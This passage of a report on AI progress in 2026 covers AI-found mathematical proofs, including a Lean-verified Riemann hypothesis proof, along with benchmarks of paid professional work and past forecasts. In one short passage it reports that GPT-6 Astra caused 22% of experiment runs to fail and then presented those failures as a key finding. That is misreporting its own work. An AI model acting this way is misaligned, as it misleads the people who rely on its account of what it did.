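| With at least one result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | About 234 |
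| Solved only in special cases | About 100 |
| With a complete Lean proof | About 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 |

The results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at between $100 and $1,000. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes proof had needed a swarm of 10,000 agents.

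### Two of the October results

The most celebrated result is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the points where the zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, equals zero. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places them on the line at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that there are none to the right of 7/8. By symmetry there are none to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip.

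The position of the zeros limits how far the number of primes below x can be from the standard estimate. The new theorem limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the estimate is right to around seven digits under the new theorem and around 37 under the full hypothesis.

The number theorist Frank Calegari called this a "very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The paper describes its contribution more modestly, as making two existing methods compatible. Its Lean statement is nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for error in translating the theorem into Lean. OpenAI did not get this proof from its usual procedure, so the proof probably took much more than three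 hours of computation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded this result six weeks later.

The second example is about equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They still did not know whether an algorithm could do this for solutions in fractions.

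An obvious way to rule out an algorithm for fractions would be to find extra equations that fractions can satisfy only if a chosen unknown is a whole number. Adding these equations would turn any question about whole numbers into one about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such equations, and the model's 62-page proof doesn't use them. But it relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so an error in either would undermine it.

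### What the numbers add

Hundreds of results across mathematics make it much harder to argue that AI succeeds only on problems that happen to suit it. That objection was more convincing for the two earlier successes, because the unit distance proof used number theory that few geometers know and Navier–Stokes already had a promising strategy. Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples. Both earlier successes had refuted a general claim by constructing an example, which left open the possibility that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Some successes also came from outside OpenAI. In July, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions, although Liu notes that experts care more about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

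OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, even by the company's own count. A mathematician who spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems would surely do far worse. But the rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen, and a large total could still come mostly from problems that existing methods can solve. The results also overlap, since the proof about fractions and at least four other papers build on the theorem about the zeta function.

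About half of the papers had not been verified when they came out. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Liu reports that a checking system called OSVerify later found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI papers in one set of tests. This means that OpenAI's model had missed errors in its own work, but not that most of the papers are wrong, since authors can often repair a mistake.

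Mathematicians still took the release seriously. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Kontorovich said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". The newspaper found mathematicians divided between excitement and alarm about what the results mean for peer review and graduate study. Liu thinks many of the results, if correct, would be milestones in their fields and publishable in top journals.

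OpenAI itself now treats such papers as unfinished. On 26 October it announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

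OpenAI's models can now produce mathematics faster than the company can read it. On 24 November OpenAI posted a paper on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps to multiply two n × n matrices, and the paper puts the best possible exponent at exactly 2.25. As part of this work, the model also proved the first lower bound of its kind on the size of a circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different, a question that had been open since the 1970s. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed the result until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

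## The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis years before most forecasters expected. The result was widely known within a day, but nobody could read the proof. OpenAI's circuit theorem, by contrast, went unnoticed until two people read its proof.

### Counting primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to 100 gives an estimate of about 30 primes, and the true count is 25. Up to a million, the same sum gives about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 129, or less than 0.2%.

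The Riemann hypothesis, if true, limits how large this error can become. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the error for primes up to x would then be less than √x ln x/(8π) once x exceeds a few thousand. For a million, that limit is about 550. By comparison, the number of heads in a million coin tosses usually misses 500,000 by a few hundred. The error in estimating the number of primes would therefore be about as small as if primes occurred at random, even though an exact rule determines which numbers are prime.

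Riemann studied the error through the zeta function, the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, with one term for every whole number. Euler had rewritten this sum as a product with one factor for each prime (Dunn 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*). The factor for 2 is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, the factor for 3 is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …, and so on. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors gives each term of the original sum once.

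Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers. Each zero in the strip between 0 and 1 adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to x, and the wave from a zero at horizontal position β grows roughly like x^β. The error therefore stays near √x only if all these zeros lie on the line at 1/2.

Alpöge proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to primes in regularly spaced sequences as zeta is related to all primes. For example, every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Up to 100, there are 5, 7, 6 and 5 primes with these endings, respectively. The generalised hypothesis implies that the four counts up to x stay nearly equal, again with errors of about √x.

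### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, posting a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. People claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, but this claim came from a serious number theorist and a computer could check it.

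Lean code on this scale had become practical only that summer. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean. By 9 November, the agents needed only 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Because nobody could read the code, it was important that the final theorem really was the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this statement, which was written well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function has no value but Lean requires one.

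Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that the checkers ran on this raw proof, which is inert data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound.

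The communities certified only the original hypothesis. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also checked the generalised one on computers at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the release's five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them.

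Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Such a coincidence is possible, since the false Collatz disproof in July passed two checkers because of two separate errors. But far more programs checked the Riemann proof, including the two that have themselves been proved reliable.

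### From Stepanov to theta lifts

André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary method in 1969. In this version, polynomials replace the whole numbers, and polynomials that do not factorise replace the primes. The coefficients come from a finite number system, such as the remainders 0 to 6 after division by 7.

Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a zero repeated many times at each point. The polynomial (x − 3)², for example, has a double zero at 3, or a zero of multiplicity two. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so if it has degree 1,000 and a zero of multiplicity 20 at every point, there are at most 50 points. For a given degree, higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

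The usual way to detect a zero's multiplicity is to differentiate. Both (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are zero at 3, which shows that the zero is at least double. Ordinary whole numbers have no derivative, so Stepanov's method does not directly apply to them.

The new proof replaces multiplicity with chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a kind of highly symmetric function, into another. Each lift substitutes for one degree of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Stepanov's multiplicities are also about the square root of the size of the number system.

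The chains lead to an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains how the hypothesis follows from this limit. The limit holds throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), such as a million to a billion, and there are such ranges for arbitrarily large Y. A zero to the right of 1/2 would make the sums exceed the limit, so no such zero exists. The symmetry of the zeta function then excludes zeros to the left of 1/2 as well. These last steps are fairly standard, and the hard part is establishing the limit.

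That takes an enormous amount of mathematics. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and automorphic forms. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them from established theories missing from Mathlib.

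### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In August an internal research version of Claude had proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line at 1/2, up from about 42%. Anthropic says the proof was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Within three weeks, Youness Lamzouri gave a talk on it in Bonn, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. The result is impressive, but such results do not rule out exceptions. There are infinitely many zeros, so even a proof that 100% of them lie on the line, as a proportion, could leave some elsewhere.

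An expert, Alpöge, guided Claude on the full proof. He had dreamed of working on the hypothesis since his student days and had learned the tools he thought it might need. His timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, starts on 6 October with a determinant in OpenAI's big release that was related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis.

By his own account, Alpöge was working with Claude on a simplified problem in which he wanted to combine two very different ideas. He then steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. They imitated a multiplicity of two and saw that more theta lifts would give higher multiplicities. The work then moved into a kind of automorphic form that Alpöge did not know well, and he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the chain of √X lifts, and Alpöge says there were dozens of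 similar moments. He warns that his descriptions of the parts where Claude was the expert partly paraphrase Claude's summaries and may make no sense.

Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Still, he is specific about who contributed what and quite modest about his own part. The account leaves open whether Claude could have found the right setting without him. Claude did not find it in August, but it did not yet have OpenAI's determinant to build on.

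Torres cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The most famous result of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do research alone than many less famous ones, but better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

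### Masullo's manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Vakil had planned to wait another year, and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

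The first proof has passed every check, but people can't read it. Masullo's draft is readable and takes a different route. If Masullo can repair its known problems, mathematicians will have a second proof whose author can explain it.

### A proof that nobody can read

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof. In their view, proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can, in principle, go through the steps alone. Historically, proving a theorem also meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then use. On this view, someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines of code has learned little beyond the fact that it is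 true.

In September, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already asked in *After Math* whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison worries them because a chess program only has to win, and nobody needs to understand its moves. If the purpose of mathematics is to give people understanding, an unexplained theorem leaves most of the work undone.

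One reply is that people do not have to take anyone's word for the Lean proof either, since they can run the checkers on their own computers. They still have to trust the checkers, but readers of ordinary proofs have to trust their own judgement, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians have also long relied on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages and which, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. When the start-up Axiom Math translated the proof into Lean in November, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

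The comparison with the classification is imperfect because specialists had written and understood each part of it, even if nobody had mastered the whole. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it contained parts that nobody, including him, understood.

A better reply is that a true theorem is useful before anyone can explain it. Yates points out that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis, and all of these are now proven. In 1997, for example, four mathematicians used the generalised version to prove that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Harald Helfgott later gave an argument that did not need the hypothesis, but it ran to more than 500 pages and was not fully checked in Lean until November 2026. Ten days later, the Riemann proof completed the 1997 argument too.

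Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, also thinks it is safe to say that the hypothesis is true, even though people do not know why. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

Those ideas are a large part of what mathematicians wanted. Williams reports that Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new type of mathematics was needed, and he compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. Zador is not a mathematician and produced the analysis automatically. Using theta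 lifts to imitate Stepanov's multiplicities does sound like a new connection between separate areas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge how useful its ideas will be.

Alpöge mostly agrees with the critics that an explanation is needed. He calls the release one step and intends to understand the argument properly and write it up. He tried to produce a written version with Claude, but it passed 250,000 pages and he thought it unfit to post. Its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. First Proof's referees had also complained about AI proofs that laboured over routine steps. Explaining a result clearly is part of a mathematician's job, and Claude was much worse at it than at finding the proof.

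### The first two weeks of explanation

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by removing everything that the final theorems did not use, but this cut only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers and one of about 76,000. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the new code takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

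Jay estimates from the length of Claude's written version that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That would still be a very long proof, but a group of specialists could read it.

Rubinstein has also written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It covers only the zeta function and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these statements in full, so readers still need the Lean code to see why they hold.

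On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Evidently a proof can be explained after it has been verified, and in this case the explaining began within days. AI has made much of the progress so far, including the rewrite and much of the guide.

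### Other theorems of late 2026

People have understood some of the other major results of these months more quickly. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead, but many other theoretical results relied on these assumptions. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

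Quanta Magazine reports that in early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the 2009 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer usually can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The proof has also passed a check in Lean.

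On 2 December Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often different class groups occur. A class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorisation into primes. Like the Riemann proof, this one had a human guide. The mathematician Carlo Pagano directed a team of AI agents, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026).

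AI models also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The theorem is about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2×2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the theorem shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI followed with another, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Both proofs have Lean versions, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem while they work through the proofs.

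## Tests of paid professional work

In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals, a result no human team matched. A month later, researchers reported that the best AI agents failed more than 97% of ordinary freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The systems that did well in expert contests still lacked job-level competence, the ability to do a whole professional job to a standard an employer or client would accept.

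### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The team came from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had also made Humanity's Last Exam. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, music, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

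An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work without asking questions. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the top agent, Manus, passed on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth about $290 each, compared with an average of $633 for the whole set. GPT-5, which had solved eleven of the ICPC problems, passed on 1.7%.

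The graders, who had to explain their decisions in writing, found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some work had several of these faults. Few of the failures involved work an expert would call difficult. For example, agents submitted eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different in every view. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires looking around a building or playing a game. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

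### An engagement ring

In one project, a client wants a new version of their engagement ring, with the rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, a narrow oval with a point at each end. The agent gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares attempts by three models from 2026 to make a ring. Claude Fable 5's ring looks much better than earlier ones, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs to protect the pointed ends of a marquise stone, which chip easily. A jeweller would want the ring redone, though someone who only glanced at the picture might accept it.

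In another project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. But its 3D model was crude and had no textures, which a grader would notice only by opening the model.

The Center also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted work by older models at the same rate as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. This is a problem for training as well as grading, because reinforcement learning needs a cheap, reliable check, and nobody yet has one for most of these projects.

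### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the earlier ones.

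Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 on a project and spent $2.34 on average. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second agent accepted it or the money ran out. The models had clearly improved too. Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold as Fable 5 and passed about half as many projects, though on a smaller budget.

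A low pass rate raises the cost of each accepted project because failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, more than the professionals' average price of $633. With Fable 5.2's pass rate and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360. The client would also have to pay someone to check which projects were acceptable.

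The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's chance of success at paid work does not fall as the time a person would need rises. Agents can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. So although Alex Wei of OpenAI measured progress in mathematics by how long a problem takes a person, a trend towards longer problems is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a particular job.

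### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has also tested models on the work of its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly and keep checking how well AI does them. The researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test held that autumn. Six models tried 11 tasks in graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

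In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch AI's style, put so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to follow it.

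A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round of tests, on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge when its work is finished.

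A model can average 82% and still fail every task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten, and so complete the task, about 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would complete the task about 60% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore leave the pass rate near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly, which may be part of what happened on the Remote Labor Index. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

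Epoch AI's result also has a selection effect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the organisers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will fail most of the rest.

### GDPval and the choice of tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a much more favourable impression of AI's ability to do real work in the same month as the first Remote Labor Index results. It describes an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their output, and scores were rising roughly linearly.

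The two tests used different tasks, which helps explain their different results. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing work common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own projects take people more than twice as long on average and include far more design, audio and video. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. In late 2025, models could apparently write a report almost as well as a professional but not produce a usable animation.

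In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their rival benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. That choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but OpenAI defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", so the industries GDPx leaves out, such as government and real estate, count too. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on GDPx, is bad at software engineering, according to Kan and colleagues.

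### Developers who misjudged their speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much AI helps people who stay in charge of the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

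The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

These tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the developers already knew their code very well, so the slowdown may not apply to other people or newer models. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged whether the tools helped them. If experienced users can make that mistake, their estimates of how much time AI saved are weak evidence, and that includes the claim that one run of Kosmos did six months of research.

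METR published a follow-up in February 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the effect was much weaker among newly recruited developers, but that METR warned of selection effects and called the result "very weak evidence". Such trials are getting harder to run because developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a trial that forbids it on some tasks, which would leave a sample of people who benefit less from it.

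The same review describes data that the company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Measuring one person's output leaves out these increases, because colleagues do the extra checking and repairs.

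### Rewriting whole programs

In 2026 AI agents also completed some very large software jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Working alone, Sumner supervised Claude, using an early version of Fable 5, and finished in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and by Sumner's account "barely anyone noticed". Willison found traces of the new version in his own copy of the tool.

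Anthropic reports that its engineers also used Fable 5.2, before its release, to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration moves a program to a different language or system.

Rewriting Bun was a far larger job than designing a ring, but the result was much easier to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, so the agents could run both and compare their behaviour. In a note reproduced by bubbles.town, Sumner reports that the Rust version passes Bun's existing tests on every platform and keeps the same architecture and data structures. The agents therefore did not have to decide how to organise the program. Agents can also translate many parts of a program separately, and Rust's compiler catches many memory errors before the program runs.

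Two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently, so the months of ordinary use are valuable extra evidence. The work also needed an expert. Willison (2026) calls Sumner's method extremely sophisticated, with trial runs and agents that looked for faults in one another's work. The Bun rewrite is good evidence that AI can do some huge and valuable jobs when it has a reliable check and a skilled supervisor, but much weaker evidence about jobs where the client has only a brief.

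### The gap at three dates

| Period | Expert result | Best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | All 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Perfect scores on the IMO problems | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge | 41.3% |

At each date, AI was much better at contests and proofs than at freelance work. The gap is just as large within a single model. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's research-level tier but about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

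No one could have predicted from the 2025 contest results alone that agents would fail nearly all of these projects. But the 2.5% score was also a poor predictor of later results, since the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Epoch AI's test gives less reason to expect the gap to close quickly. The highest average score rose from 65% to 82% between two rounds a month apart, but there was still no task on which a model met the staff standard.

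### Whether the tests are fair

The Remote Labor Index puts AI at a disadvantage by counting every human deliverable as a success. The organisers kept only projects that the professional had completed properly, and freelancers chose which of their past work to offer. Nobody gave the same briefs to a second group of freelancers, so the human score to compare with 41.3% is unknown, but it is surely below 100%.

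Unlike freelancers, the agents also could not ask a client what a vague instruction meant or make changes after seeing a first draft. The graders knew which work came from AI and had learned about its common faults in training, which may have made them stricter. Epoch AI likewise allowed one attempt without feedback, whereas a new employee would normally improve with comments from colleagues.

Other design choices favour AI. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, belonging to a team or waiting weeks for results, such as tutoring, project management and customer service. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could pass every project and still do worse than people at such work. Agents in these tests also always start with a brief, whereas a person in a permanent job has to notice what needs doing.

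Accurate grading matters more as scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree almost as often. The team's own checks are better evidence of accuracy. It reviewed every deliverable the graders had accepted, and it found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects. Graders spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, which was enough when most faults were obvious. Faults like Fable 5's prongs or GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture take longer to find, and a client might discover them only after paying.

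## How the results compared with forecasts

Many people had forecast the dates or probabilities of the mathematical milestones, including AI researchers in large surveys, users of forecasting websites, and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on world events). Most expected the milestones much later than they came. LEAP in the table is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members have answered new questions about AI every month since June 2025.

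| Made in | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Paul Christiano | Under 8% chance of AI winning IMO gold by 2025 | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 16% chance of the same | As above |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% chance of the same | As above |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% chance of the same | As above |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, median | AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
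| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents, median | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| April 2025 | AI 2027, a scenario | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 2025 | LEAP experts, median | 20.4% chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026, not yet official |
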